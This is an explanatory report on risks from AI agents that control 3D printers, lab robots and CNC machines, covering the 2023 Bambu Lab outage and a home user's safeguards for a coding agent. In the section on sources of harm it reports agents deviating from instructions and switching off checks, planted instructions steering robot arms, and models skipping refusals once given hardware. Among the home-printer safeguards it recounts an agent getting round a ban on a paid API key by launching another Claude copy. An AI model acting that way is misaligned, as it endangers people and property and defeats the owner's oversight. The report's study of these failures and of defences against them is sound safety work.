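# Risks from AI agents that control fabrication equipment directly

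## How an AI agent comes to run a machine, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. Most agents write code, search the web or handle files, but they can send commands in the same way to fabrication equipment, which makes or alters physical things under computer control. This equipment includes 3D printers, laboratory robots and CNC machines (mills, lathes and similar machines that cut material along a programmed path). When an agent controls such a machine, the agent's errors or people's misuse of it can ruin a part, break the machine, start a fire or injure someone.

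Software was choosing actions for laboratory instruments long before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first AI system to directly control laboratory equipment to work that Jan Żytkow and colleagues published in 1990. More recently, general-purpose models have become able to operate hardware they weren't trained on. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compared nine models on physical robot arms and found that they could handle a variety of tasks, though not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of actions. Between July and October 2026, their performance improved at a pace equal to doubling every 54 days, so this limitation may not last long.

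### From a typed goal to a moving motor

Suppose the owner of a 3D printer types "check that the printer heats and moves" to an agent. The model breaks the request into steps and, for each step, writes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. The model outputs only text, so a program around it extracts each tool call and forwards it to a server, which stores the machine's address and translates the call into commands the machine accepts.

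Many agents make these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools, including machines, to an agent. A request to move a print head might look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_head",
            "arguments": {"x": 50, "y": 50, "z": 10}}}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers such requests, lets the model choose which tool to call. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show a confirmation prompt. Its requirements apply to the server, which must validate its inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A developer can meet all of these requirements and still release a printer server that lets an agent operate the printer without human approval.

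Most 3D printers and CNC machines execute G-code, a line-by-line command language. For the owner's request, the server might send a printer four lines:

```
G28
M104 S200
G1 X50 Y50 Z10 F3000
M104 S0
```

G28 homes the machine by moving each axis until it reaches a switch or probe, which fixes the zero point. M104 S200 sets the nozzle's target temperature to 200 °C, and the machine runs the next line without waiting for the nozzle to heat up. The G1 command moves the head in a straight line to a point 50 mm along both horizontal axes and 10 mm above the bed, at no more than 3,000 mm a minute. M104 S0 switches the heater off.

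The program is harmless but contains a mistake. Because M104 does not wait for the nozzle to heat, the move finishes within a few seconds and the last line turns the heater off long before the nozzle gets near 200 °C. The printer still acknowledges all four commands, so an agent that relied on the acknowledgements would wrongly report that the heating test had succeeded.

Firmware, the software inside a machine that turns commands into motion and heat, calculates the pulses for each motor, reads the temperature sensor and switches the heater on and off. Printer firmware commonly also rejects a target temperature above a fixed maximum. That rule is a simple interlock, a device or rule that physically or electronically prevents an action while a condition is unsafe. A door switch that cuts power to a mill's spindle is another, and both work regardless of why a command was sent.

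Designs differ in how much of the control code the agent writes. *PUDA* (2026) describes a control system for self-driving labs, which are automated laboratories where software uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. The agent picks named commands and fills in their parameters, and driver code that people have reviewed moves the hardware. The agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. Other designs let the agent write and run its own control program, which makes it more flexible but leaves fewer places to catch a bad command.

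### The common routes to a machine

The most direct way for an AI agent to run a fabrication machine is through a 3D printer's web interface. Many printers serve a page on the local network with buttons for heating the printer, moving its parts and starting a job. Each button sends a request to the printer, and an agent on the same network can send the same request. Nobody designed the page with agents in mind, so an agent can use every control on it that the owner can.

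The developer of an MCP server chooses which of a machine's functions an agent can use. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, connected an agent to a sputtering machine, which coats surfaces with layers about a nanometre thick. Their server offers 17 tools in three tiers. An agent with access to only the lowest tier can inspect the machine but cannot start anything, and the interlocks that stop a human operator at the control panel also stop the agent. The restrictions did not prevent useful work. After two rounds of feedback from measurements, the agent's mirrors came within 0.79% of the target layer spacing. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of a Model Hardware Standard for laboratory and factory devices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*,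 the standard records how a device works and the limits on its safe use, such as a robot arm's speed and angles. Written limits protect a machine only if something between the agent and the hardware enforces them.

Factories have their own standards, such as the widely used OPC UA, which lets an industrial machine publish its variables and the functions that other software may call. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a basic use in which a worker types "Set temperature to 80 °C" and the model writes the new value to the machine's temperature variable. A separate tool, rather than the model, does the arithmetic for requests such as a 10% reduction.

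An agent controls machines less directly in a cloud lab, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. The agent submits an experiment, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, and the laboratory's own systems turn it into machine commands.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, October 2026) combines two of these routes. It describes a simulation of a small factory in which six modules around a hexagonal conveyor place wooden blocks on plates, inspect them and deliver them. Each module publishes a few functions through OPC UA, and an MCP server presents those functions to an agent as tools. The agent sees only each tool's name, description and argument format. Another program tracks where every plate is, gives the model this information before each decision, and hides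 any tool that makes no physical sense at that moment. For instance, an agent cannot inspect a plate until the inspection module has loaded it.

The researchers ran nine production tasks ten times each, with three ways of dividing the work. A single agent in charge of everything completed 93% of the runs, as did a group of agents working as equals, while a group with a central coordinator completed 87%. The differences were larger on the tasks with silent faults, where a command reports success but nothing happens. When one stretch of conveyor failed this way, the coordinator rerouted the plates in all ten runs, the group of equals in five and the single agent in four. When one assembly module held only defective blocks, the coordinator found the alternative in two of ten runs and otherwise repeatedly cycled between assembly and inspection.

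All of this happened in simulation. On a real production line, a loop like that would use up material as well as waste computing time. Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents instead write a production program, test it in simulation and hand it to an engineer, who approves it before it reaches any hardware.

### Why a physical mistake is harder to contain

People can usually undo a mistake in software by restoring the file or rolling back the database. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a robot's mistake is often irreversible. The same is true when a cutter runs through a clamp or a reagent goes into the wrong vial.

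Whether a physical command is safe also depends on the situation. G28 is routine on an idle printer, but halfway through a print it can drive the nozzle into the part on the bed. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) notes that on CNC machines, G-code that has no syntax errors and matches the intended shape can still make the tool hit something if an operator has since moved a fixture or loaded a larger block of stock. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of a kettle, which pours with the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish the safe pour from the dangerous one.

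An agent would need to know the state of the machine and its surroundings, but it sees only part of that. For example, whether a centrifuge is safe to run depends on whether the rotor is sealed and what is in the tubes. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that a device's software interface typically reports neither.

Even the state that an interface reports can be misleading. On the sputtering machine, every command that changes something returns as soon as the control software accepts it. If an interlock blocks the action a moment later, the block appears only in the event log. Penkov and colleagues found that the software accepted one form of command but discarded it without recording it anywhere, so a power supply stayed off when the caller had every reason to think it was on. An abort command returned immediately, although the shutdown took about 30 seconds. Their remedy is to follow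 each command with a second call that reads the machine's actual condition. This check would have exposed the false heating test above, but it cannot reveal a hazard that no sensor measures.

A print or a coating run takes hours, often overnight, so a heater or a jammed axis can start a fire or hurt someone after the agent has finished its turn and the staff have gone home.

### Four sources of harm

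The agent may make a mistake. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, describes models that write protocols that look correct but are physically dangerous, because a model can write fluently about a procedure without understanding the materials. Tests on robot arms give some idea of how often this happens. *LEASH* (2026) introduced RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. In one, a robot must put a cup on a coaster when a laptop lies in between. Six leading models caused harm in 9% to 77% of the tasks, so the choice of model matters a good deal. These percentages are for tabletop robot arms and should not be applied to mills or printers. The safeguards suited to such mistakes are interlocks, a simulation before the run, and a check of the machine's live state just before each action.

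An agent may also pursue its goal in a way that its instructions prohibit, for example by switching off a check that keeps stopping the job. Instructions alone are therefore weak protection. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026), which describes an agent that maintained a camera in a fruit-fly incubator, cites earlier findings that agents driving instruments deviate from their instructions. The paper adds that the privileges this agent needed for repairs would also have let it interrupt the recording or change the analysis code. The appropriate safeguard is a permission that the agent cannot change. In the sputtering experiment, the control software enforced the tiers, and a person entered every measurement used to judge the mirrors, so the agent could not improve its score by editing the data. Penkov and colleagues say that nobody has yet deliberately tried to break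 these barriers.

In other cases the agent and its user both mean well, but a third party plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a vendor's update notes. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models in control of a robot arm, mostly in simulation. Planted instructions led to the harmful result in more than 80% of cases with every model, though on a small set of tasks. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), which describes an agent running a physics experiment, puts hostile text and honest reasoning errors in one threat model because either can lead the agent to issue an unsafe command without ill intent. Protection then has to work without the agent's cooperation, by checking each command outside the model, giving the agent few tools, and keeping safety settings where the agent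 cannot change them.

The remaining source of harm is a user who wants something harmful made, and the machine may work perfectly while making it. An interlock stops a command that would cause overheating, whether it came from a mistake or a planted instruction, but it doesn't prevent the machine from making an object that is itself dangerous. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction in biology, warning against presenting a laboratory's collision controls as a complete policy against misuse. Safeguards against misuse examine the request and the person behind it. They include refusal by the model, customer screening (checking who a customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose), and software that compares a design with known firearm parts.

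AI models do not seem to refuse hazardous requests reliably once they have a machine to control. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same five hazardous requests, first as text and then with a robot to command. The models refused 73% of the text requests and between 18% and 25% of the robot ones. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the grippers directly. Only one of the five requests is openly violent. The others sound ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner, where the can holds compressed air. Much of the drop therefore reflects a failure to think through hazards rather than a willingness to help with harm. In 174 runs where models went ahead with the can, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite those dangers in conversation.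 Only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, which suggests that models check for danger at the start and seldom do so again.

Sun and Zhang recorded no refusals, and unsafe outcomes in 72% to 94% of runs. They also found more harm when a model reasoned for longer. Since the agents never refused, that difference came entirely from how often they finished what they had started. Some harm was avoided only because the agents failed at the task, which will happen less often as models improve.

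### How closely a person is involved

In the most demanding arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. This suits rare, consequential steps but scales badly to long sequences. In the simulated factory, the simplest order needed at least 18 tool calls, and one of the hardest took as many as 292 before it succeeded. Someone clicking through that many prompts will probably stop reading them. *PUDA* can require approval for higher-risk actions only, which helps if somebody has sorted the actions correctly beforehand. The approver also needs to see the machine's current state along with the command, because G28 looks the same whether or not a print is under way.

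Alternatively, a person can watch the machine and stop it. This works only if the person notices a problem in time and the machine stops quickly. The sputtering machine took 30 seconds to shut down, so a person could notice a problem in time and still be unable to stop the machine quickly enough. Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The guidance advises limiting such control without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. It is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, so it doesn't cover workshops or homes.

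When no person is present, safety depends on what the builders put in place beforehand. *Safe-SDL* notes that traditional laboratory safety rules assume someone is there to judge and intervene. During development of the incubator camera, unrelated work on the software stopped the recording, and nobody noticed for 51 hours. Sadler and colleagues then moved the recording into a simple program that runs without the agent, and set up an outside service that messages the researcher's phone when the device stops checking in. The agent was later logged out for eleven days, and this caused no gaps in the recording. They also want a person to be able to reach the instrument and unplug it. If that person arrives late, a failed camera will have missed some pictures, but a failed heater could destroy the room.

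How much involvement is enough therefore depends on the machine, the material and the surroundings. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for a printer whose owner sits beside it does not cover the same printer running unattended overnight.

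## The 2023 outage that made Bambu Lab printers start by themselves

On 15 August 2023, some Bambu Lab 3D printers around the world started jobs that their owners had not requested. Bambu Lab's cloud service, which passes print jobs from an owner's computer or phone to the printer, had a fault that made it send out old commands. Idle printers accepted any well-formed start command from the cloud. AI was not involved, but an AI agent that repeats a request, or whose request arrives late, could cause the same damage.

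### How old commands reached idle printers

Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023) reports outages from 10:03 to 11:10 UTC and from 12:11 to 12:23. The first began around midday in central Europe and at about 3 a.m. in California. Customers could not send jobs from Bambu Studio, the company's desktop program, and some printers that were switched on started by themselves. The company first guessed that its cloud had sent jobs to printers without receiving confirmation, so the cloud treated finished jobs as undelivered and sent them again once service returned.

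Three days later, Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) gave a fuller explanation. The cloud connection used two clients for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, and one of them timed out and disconnected. The service normally reconnects automatically, but it reported success when it had not reconnected, and print-start messages piled up. When the connection failed again, the service detected the failure, reconnected properly and sent the accumulated messages. Idle printers that received one started printing. If this second failure was the 12:11 outage, the oldest messages were about two hours old.

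Automatic retries added to the load. Bambu Studio sent a print request again as soon as it could reach the cloud. So many requests arrived together that the servers could not answer them in time, which led to more requests. Some confused users also sent their jobs again by hand. The backlog made prints start late, and the repeated requests and missing confirmations probably caused some jobs to run twice.

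Fabbaloo's *Unintended Printathon* (2023) reported that the printers seemed to be repeating their most recent job. Owners who had cleared the plate got a second copy. On other machines the first object was still there, and the toolhead smashed into it, since a printer lays its first layer a fraction of a millimetre above the plate. TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023) described damage to two models, the P1P and the X1C. Bambu Lab offered repairs, spare parts and replacement filament, but did not give the number of printers affected in either of its posts.

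The printers checked that they were idle before starting, but a printer counted as idle whenever no job was running, even if a finished object was still on its plate.

### Three checks for a start command

Before acting on a start command, a machine needs to check that the command is recent, that it has not already carried the command out, and that it is physically ready. Bambu Lab promised fixes for the first and last of these.

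The printer would compare each job's timestamp with the current time and discard any job that was too old. The company had already added this check to its servers, but said the printers' firmware needed changes too. Checking at the printer is safer because a message can get stuck after it leaves the server. The check depends on a correct clock and a sensible age limit. A ten-minute limit, for instance, would reject a command from two hours ago but let through a duplicate sent 30 seconds after the original.

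Catching duplicates takes a different check, which neither of the company's posts mentioned. Each job can carry a unique number, and the printer can keep a record of the numbers it has started. The server can then resend a job without causing a second print, and an owner who wants another copy creates a new job with a new number. An AI agent whose tool call times out can't tell whether the command failed or only the reply got lost. The printer can ignore a retry that uses the same job number, but it can't recognize the duplicate if the agent creates a new job.

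To make sure printers were physically ready to print, Bambu Lab promised two versions of a plate check. Its X1 printers have a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Before every print, they would use it to look for objects left on the plate and ask the user to step in if they found one. The cheaper P1 printers have no lidar, so they would ask the user to confirm that the plate was clean. Users can answer from their computer or phone, so they might confirm without looking. Even so, the prompt would have prevented most of the August collisions, because a sleeping owner would not have answered it. Both checks would be on by default, but owners could turn them off.

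Under another fix, printers would monitor the temperature of the nozzle and bed and switch off the heaters if they detected a fault. TechSpot called the fire hazard arguably the most serious part of the incident, since the printers had started with nobody watching, although a heater fault did not cause the outage. Bambu Lab also revised the faulty reconnection logic on its servers and increased database capacity to handle bursts of requests. It promised to improve LAN mode, in which a printer takes jobs over the local network, so that owners could keep printing when the cloud failed.

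### The authorization system of 2025

In January 2025 Bambu Lab announced a further control, which restricts the software that can operate a printer. Bambu Lab's *Firmware Update Introducing New Authorization Control System* (2025) lists the operations that need authorization:

- linking a printer to an account or unlinking it
- starting remote video
- upgrading the firmware
- starting a print over the cloud or the local network
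- controlling movement, temperature, fans, calibration and the unit that feeds filament

Reading the printer's status and starting a print from a memory card do not require authorization. The authorization system came first to the X1 series. Bambu Studio users would notice little change, but other programs would have to send jobs through a new application called Bambu Connect.

The company gave two security reasons. Its cloud had received up to 30 million unauthorized requests a day, along with deliberate attempts to overwhelm it. It also warned that an intruder who controlled a printer's motors and heaters could do serious harm. The traffic is a reason to protect the cloud, but it doesn't explain why a print sent over a home network should need authorization. Bambu Lab defended that requirement by arguing that malicious software on another device in the house could reach the printer even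 in LAN mode.

Hackaday's *New Bambu Lab Firmware Update Adds Mandatory Authorization Control System* (2025) objected that one of the exploits the company cited involved printers from another manufacturer, Anycubic, and that such attacks mostly affect printers exposed to the internet. There were also practical complaints, because the update cut off direct control from add-on touchscreens, home-automation software, and OrcaSlicer, a popular alternative to Bambu Studio for turning designs into printer commands. It also blocked the outside management software that businesses with many printers depended on. Many owners felt that the company was taking away control of something they had already bought.

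The restrictions also affected OctoEverywhere's software, a safety tool that watches a print for signs of failure and can pause it. With authorization on, the software can still detect a failing print but can't pause it. Pausing a print is much less risky than starting one, so there is a good case for letting more programs send pause commands.

Within days of the announcement, Bambu Lab offered a compromise. Its *Updates and Third-Party Integration with Bambu Connect* describes a standard LAN mode, which keeps authorization but needs neither an internet connection nor an account, and an optional Developer Mode, which lets other programs control the printer directly. The owner has to turn on Developer Mode at the printer and take responsibility for securing the network. According to Bambu Lab's *MQTT command verification failed. Please update Studio or Handy*, a printer in this mode accepts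 every control command without checking where it came from. Bambu Lab does not provide customer support for Developer Mode.

Frey (2025) reported in *Bambu Lab's Controversial 'Authorization Control' Hits Budget 3D Printers* that both the authorization system and Developer Mode had reached the cheaper A and P series by June 2025.

### The position in 2026

Owners still face much the same choice. According to SimplyPrint's *Bambu Lab*, a setup guide for printer-management software, a printer on current firmware blocks outside control while it is connected to the company's cloud. To use SimplyPrint, the owner must disconnect the printer from the cloud and turn on Developer Mode. Some owners avoid the choice by staying on old firmware, but they miss later security fixes. Others have turned to Bambuddy, free software that runs on the owner's own computer and replaces the company's cloud (Papp,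 *Bambuddy Says Bye To Bambu Lab Cloud Services*, June 2026).

Businesses can also use a box costing about $600 that connects their own software to their printers over the local network (Schwaar, 2026, *Bambu Lab Quietly Launches Fleet Hub for Custom Printer Fleet Integration*). The software and the box authenticate each other with digital certificates, and the box can work offline after activation.

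In the spring of 2026 the dispute resumed over access to the cloud. A developer, Paweł Jarczak, had released a version of OrcaSlicer that could again control printers through Bambu Lab's servers. In *Setting the record straight on Cloud Access and Community*, Bambu Lab accused the program of posing as the official Bambu Studio and warned that thousands of such programs could overload its servers. Jarczak took his version down but rejected the accusation. Geerling (2026), in *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract*, defended him, arguing that he had used Bambu Lab's published code unchanged. Geerling added that the company's security is poor if its only protection against overload is a name that any program can give.

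The dispute then spread to the software's licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026) accuses the company of breaking the licence by keeping its networking component secret and by pressing Jarczak to remove his program. According to Mensley's *Bambu Lab's Bind* (2026), Bambu Lab replied that the licence does not cover the component because it is separate and optional. The company also said it regretted that its messages to Jarczak had come across as a legal threat. The Conservancy, a non-profit that defends open-source licences, has started to reverse-engineer the component. In July, after reaching its fundraising target of $250,007, it said it was hiring a lawyer to prepare for possible lawsuits (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Right to Repair Fundraiser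 Goal Reached*, 2026).

### What authorization proves

The authorization system would probably not have prevented the 2023 incident. The old commands came through Bambu Lab's own cloud, and real customers had sent many of them from its official software. The problem was when the commands arrived, so a check on the sender would have let them through.

Authorization can at best establish which software sent a command, and even that depends on how the software identifies itself. Bambu Lab acknowledged that its servers could not distinguish Jarczak's program from Bambu Studio. Certificates are harder to imitate because each depends on a secret key, but they become unreliable if the key leaks. According to Slashdot, the key inside Bambu Connect became public within days of the 2025 announcement, and the company said this did not change its plans.

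Fleet Hub has stronger protection. Bambu Lab's *Fleet Hub 安全白皮书 v1.0*, a security paper in Chinese, describes three layers: certificates identify the machines and services, an account determines what a service may do, and temporary tokens limit how long a session lasts. Each Fleet Hub works with one outside service and has a single account for software that sends commands. If a factory lets both its scheduling program and an AI agent send jobs through that service, the hub can confirm that a job came from the service, but the factory needs its own records to find out whether the agent sent it.

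Authorization also does little to check the job itself. Bambu Connect accepts print files prepared in other programs, so the printer can verify which application delivered a file but not who or what wrote it. An AI agent could write a file with the wrong temperature for the filament, and an approved application would deliver it like any other. An agent with permission to use the official software could also start a print on a plate that isn't clear. A token tied to one command, like those used in a quantum physics lab discussed later, can limit what a sender does with its access, but somebody still has to judge whether that command is sensible.

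Agents may also operate these printers with authorization switched off. Conare's *Bambu Lab MCP Server* describes software that lets an AI agent operate a Bambu Lab printer, and it recommends turning on Developer Mode, which disables authorization. The server has safeguards, including a list of blocked G-code commands and limits on temperature. Unlike authorization, these safeguards check what a command would do, so they could stop an agent from overheating the nozzle. But they cover only commands sent through the server, and in Developer Mode any other program on the network with the printer's access code can send commands directly. An owner who wants the limits to apply to every program has to put them in the printer's firmware.

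## A coding agent on a home 3D printer

Tim Trailor runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a home server that also controls three 3D printers. In March 2026 he lost two 12-hour prints within a week to commands that are harmless when a printer is idle. He then put limits in the printer's firmware and in several other places. In *Six layers of defence for an AI agent over a 3D printer*, he explains the six safeguards he ended up with and what each one misses.

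### The two lost prints

His main printer, a Sovol SV08 Max, runs open-source firmware called Klipper, and a companion program called Moonraker accepts commands for it over the home network. Claude Code can send G-code through Moonraker, upload print files, and log in to the Linux computer that hosts the printer's controller. Ordinary background programs on the server also monitor the printers, and in March some could send commands too. The essay describes all three printers as Klipper-based, but Trailor's manual, *Personal AI Operating Environment* (2026), lists the third as a Bambu Lab A1, which uses a different protocol and which Klipper's built-in safeguards cannot protect.

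On 5 March a printer received the command SAVE_CONFIG partway through a job, apparently while the job was paused. SAVE_CONFIG saves changed settings and then restarts the firmware. A restart ends the job and cuts power to the motors, so the print head can drop onto the unfinished object. Trailor's logs showed that a clog detector had started an automatic recovery routine, and something in that routine had sent the command. On 11 March a background program tried to clear a printer error by sending FIRMWARE_RESTART, which restarts the firmware directly, while another print was running.

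For both dates, the essay attributes the command to the agent in one place and to background software in another. Trailor's shorter post, *A personal AI operating environment*, attributes both commands to background programs, which fits the logs. If that is right, no language model sent the command that destroyed either print. But an agent trying to fix an error could easily send the same commands, and the essay says Trailor's agent did so twice.

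### The six safeguards

Trailor began with a text file of rules that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. It lists the commands allowed during a print and prohibits FIRMWARE_RESTART and SAVE_CONFIG without permission. The rules prevent obvious mistakes but fail when the agent is recovering from an error or relying on an old reading of the printer's state. Trailor concludes that a text rule depends on the agent to follow it and cannot block a command.

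The March incidents are weak evidence for this, since background programs never read the file. A billing mistake described in the manual is better evidence. The agent had been instructed not to use a paid API key, but it started another copy of Claude with the key available, which cost £60. Trailor then wrote four lines of code that remove the key before any such program starts, so compliance no longer depends on the agent.

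He did the same for printer commands with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before every tool call and that can cancel the call. If the call would send G-code to a printer, the hook asks Moonraker what the printer is doing. While the printer is printing or paused, the hook lets through only a short allowlist:

- showing a message on the printer's screen
- adjusting the nozzle height
- changing the print speed (50% to 150%) or the flow of plastic (80% to 120%)
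- setting the fan speed
- pausing, resuming, or cancelling with a special confirmed command

An industry body, PWG (2019), circulated a list of safe commands for 3D printing, the "Safe G-Code Subset", years before agents could use one. Trailor's list applies only during a job, so the agent can still calibrate and maintain an idle printer. The hook doesn't catch commands sent to the printer from outside Claude Code, or permitted commands that are wrong for the job, such as one that halves the speed of a print that needs full speed. It also stops working if someone edits or disables it.

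Another weakness, which Trailor does not discuss, is that the list leaves out M112, which Klipper's *G Codes* gives as the emergency stop, and the commands that turn off a heater. An agent that noticed smoke on a camera could pause or cancel the print but not use the emergency stop. The allowlist protects the print well, but a fire is worse than a lost print, so commands that only make the machine safer should be available in every state.

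Klipper also lets an owner replace a built-in command with a macro, a short script stored on the printer. Trailor's version of SAVE_CONFIG returns an error during a job and otherwise runs the original command. It applies to every sender, including background programs and the touchscreen. His macro for G28, the homing command, was harder to write because Klipper reports that it is printing before it runs a job's opening commands, which include homing. Checking only for an active job would have blocked every print at the start. The macro therefore refuses G28 only if a job is active and the axes are already homed. However, if the motors switch off during a long pause, the printer no longer counts as homed, and the macro would allow G28 with a half-finished object on the bed.

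Trailor says that a macro cannot override FIRMWARE_RESTART. Moonraker Home Assistant, an add-on for home-automation software, lists the restart as a separate Moonraker function, while homing is sent as G-code. So the macros do not cover the command that destroyed the second print. The agent can also log in to the computer that stores the macros, so they protect against a mistaken command but not against an agent that edits the file.

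Treating every sender of a command alike can also cause trouble. In the forum thread *How to Add Confirmation for Cancel_Print Only When Commanded from the UI*, a Klipper owner describes adding a confirmation prompt to the cancel command. The printer's safety systems used the same command to stop a print when something went wrong, so the prompt delayed those stops too.

Trailor made the background programs check the printer's state before each command. According to the essay, he rewrote the program behind the 11 March restart so that it cannot send FIRMWARE_RESTART during a job. According to the shorter post, he removed the program's recovery function altogether, along with three other automated helpers. One of these helpers, a monitor for the backup power supply, had ruined three or four prints by itself. The manual now limits any new background program to observing and sending alerts.

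Trailor reserves FIRMWARE_RESTART and the related RESTART for himself, even when the printer is idle. He adopted this rule after weaker ones failed, including an instruction to check the printer's state first. Under an absolute ban, the agent doesn't have to judge the state correctly. Trailor could still make the same mistake himself, and the ban depends on the hook and the background programs to enforce it.

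The last safeguard is an audit log, a lasting record of commands, decisions and machine states. It doesn't block commands, but Trailor used it to trace the SAVE_CONFIG command to the faulty routine the same evening. He could only use the log to investigate activity it recorded, so he later extended it to cover direct calls to Moonraker, remote logins and touchscreen input.

### The same command when idle and mid-print

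Suppose the agent sends G28 to an idle printer. The written rules allow it, and the hook checks Moonraker, finds no active job, and lets the call through. The macro then runs the original homing command without needing Trailor's approval, and the log records it.

The written rules forbid the agent from sending G28 halfway through a print. If it does so anyway, the hook finds that the printer is busy and that G28 is not on the allowlist, so it cancels the call before the command reaches the printer. The hook doesn't run if a background program sends G28. In that case, the program's own check should block the command, and if that check fails, the macro returns an error because the axes are homed.

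These checks can still fail if the printer's state changes after a program reads it but before the program acts. A program might read that the printer is idle just before the owner starts a print at the touchscreen, and then send its command during the new print. Trailor has not seen this happen and expects the macros to catch it. They would catch SAVE_CONFIG and usually G28, because the printer checks its own state when it runs them, but they would not catch FIRMWARE_RESTART. That is a good reason not to give automated programs access to FIRMWARE_RESTART at all.

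The reported state can also already be out of date when software reads it. In July, Bambuddy (2026), the free replacement for Bambu Lab's cloud, documented a bug in its own software that involved no AI. The software treated a printer reporting "finish" as idle, but a printer can keep reporting this for tens of seconds after accepting a new job. This contributed to the software sending two start commands about three minutes apart. On the A1 mini, the second command cancels the running print, and one owner lost several jobs in a night.

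The hook waits up to two seconds for Moonraker to reply and, according to Trailor, blocks the command if no reply comes. This is the right default, because a printer can keep printing while its network connection is down. Blocking the command also does little harm, since a command sent through Moonraker would probably not arrive either. However, the core code that Trailor published blocks commands only if the reply is "printing" or "paused", so it allows every command when there is no reply. He says that the full version handles this case, but a reader who copied the short version would not have that protection.

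### How much the account shows

Trailor writes in the shorter post that he has lost no prints to automation since he added the last safeguard. He doesn't say how many prints he has run or how many commands the hook has blocked. The latest change he dates was on 7 April and the manual is from 23 April, so his record may cover only a few weeks. He also gives no comparison, and in the same period he removed the four automated helpers, two of which had sent the March commands. Removing them might have prevented a repeat without any of the other changes.

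He also describes an April test in which two Claude Code sessions and models from Google and OpenAI reviewed the whole system during a 20-hour print. The print finished, and Trailor concludes that every safety layer held. He does not report any of the models sending a dangerous command, so the safeguards may not have had to block one.

The essay gives only one specific example of the hook preventing a problem. Trailor writes that the day after he installed the hook, a background program sent FIRMWARE_RESTART and the hook intercepted it. But the hook runs only when Claude Code makes a tool call, so it could not have stopped a command from an independent program. Perhaps Claude Code sent the command, or a different check blocked it.

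According to the manual, some of Trailor's security hooks, which it does not identify, misread their input from the day he wrote them and let every command through for months. He found the fault only when he fed them realistic tool calls and checked whether they blocked the right ones. He now has 78 such tests, which run in less than six seconds. The need to test safeguards this way is probably the most useful lesson in the account for other owners, because a broken safeguard looks the same as a working one until a dangerous command arrives.

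### What ready-made printer servers require

Owners who do not want to write their own safeguards can install an MCP server for their printer. These servers differ widely in what they require before they start a print or turn on a heater.

OctoEverywhere's *MCP Server For 3D Printing* has the narrowest controls. It lists tools for reading the printer's status, viewing its camera, and pausing, cancelling or resuming a job, but none for starting a print or heating the printer. An agent can use it to watch over a print that a person has started.

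Glama's directory page *MCP 3D Printer Server* describes a server that works with seven kinds of printer system and has much wider controls and stricter checks. A person must confirm every print and every command that turns on a heater. The server compares all the temperatures in the print file with limits the agent cannot raise, which are set for the printer and the material. It also prints from a copy of the exact file it checked, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the print. Cancelling a job or turning off a heater never needs confirmation.

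The confirmation uses an MCP feature called elicitation. nanohub-mcp's *Elicitation* explains that the server sends a form to the user's application, so the question goes to the person rather than the model. The printer server refuses to work with applications that cannot show the form. Owners can turn off most confirmations for unattended use, but the first print after a finished job still needs one, because the printer's report cannot prove that the plate is clear. This requirement would have helped in the Bambu Lab outage. The developers tested these checks mostly on simulated connections, with one run on a real printer. They describe the version covering every printer type as their next release.

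Glama's *Klipper MCP Server* describes a server with more than 100 tools, including one that runs any G-code command and one that restarts the firmware. A single setting, off by default, enables G-code commands and temperature changes. Deleting files or rebooting the system requires a PIN. The documentation doesn't specify whether a firmware restart requires the setting or the PIN, and it mentions no check for a running print. Once the owner turns the setting on, the agent appears able to do the same things during a print as when the printer is idle, a situation that Trailor's hook prevents.

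Kiln, a server with about 880 tools, lets the owner approve every print or allow one printer to run by itself for a chosen time. It tracks what is on the build plate and won't start a print over a finished part until a person or a camera check confirms that the plate is clear. For each approved print, Kiln issues a single-use authorization token showing that the owner has approved this file on this printer. It also switches off idle heaters after 30 minutes by default. Trailor's rule against automatic action would prohibit this, though turning off a forgotten heater is much safer than restarting a busy printer.

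Kiln also gives the agent written rules in its *Agent Skill Definition*, which warns that physical actions are irreversible and tells the agent to follow the rules strictly. Such rules make sense alongside enforced checks, because an agent that knows the limits will waste fewer attempts on commands the software would refuse.

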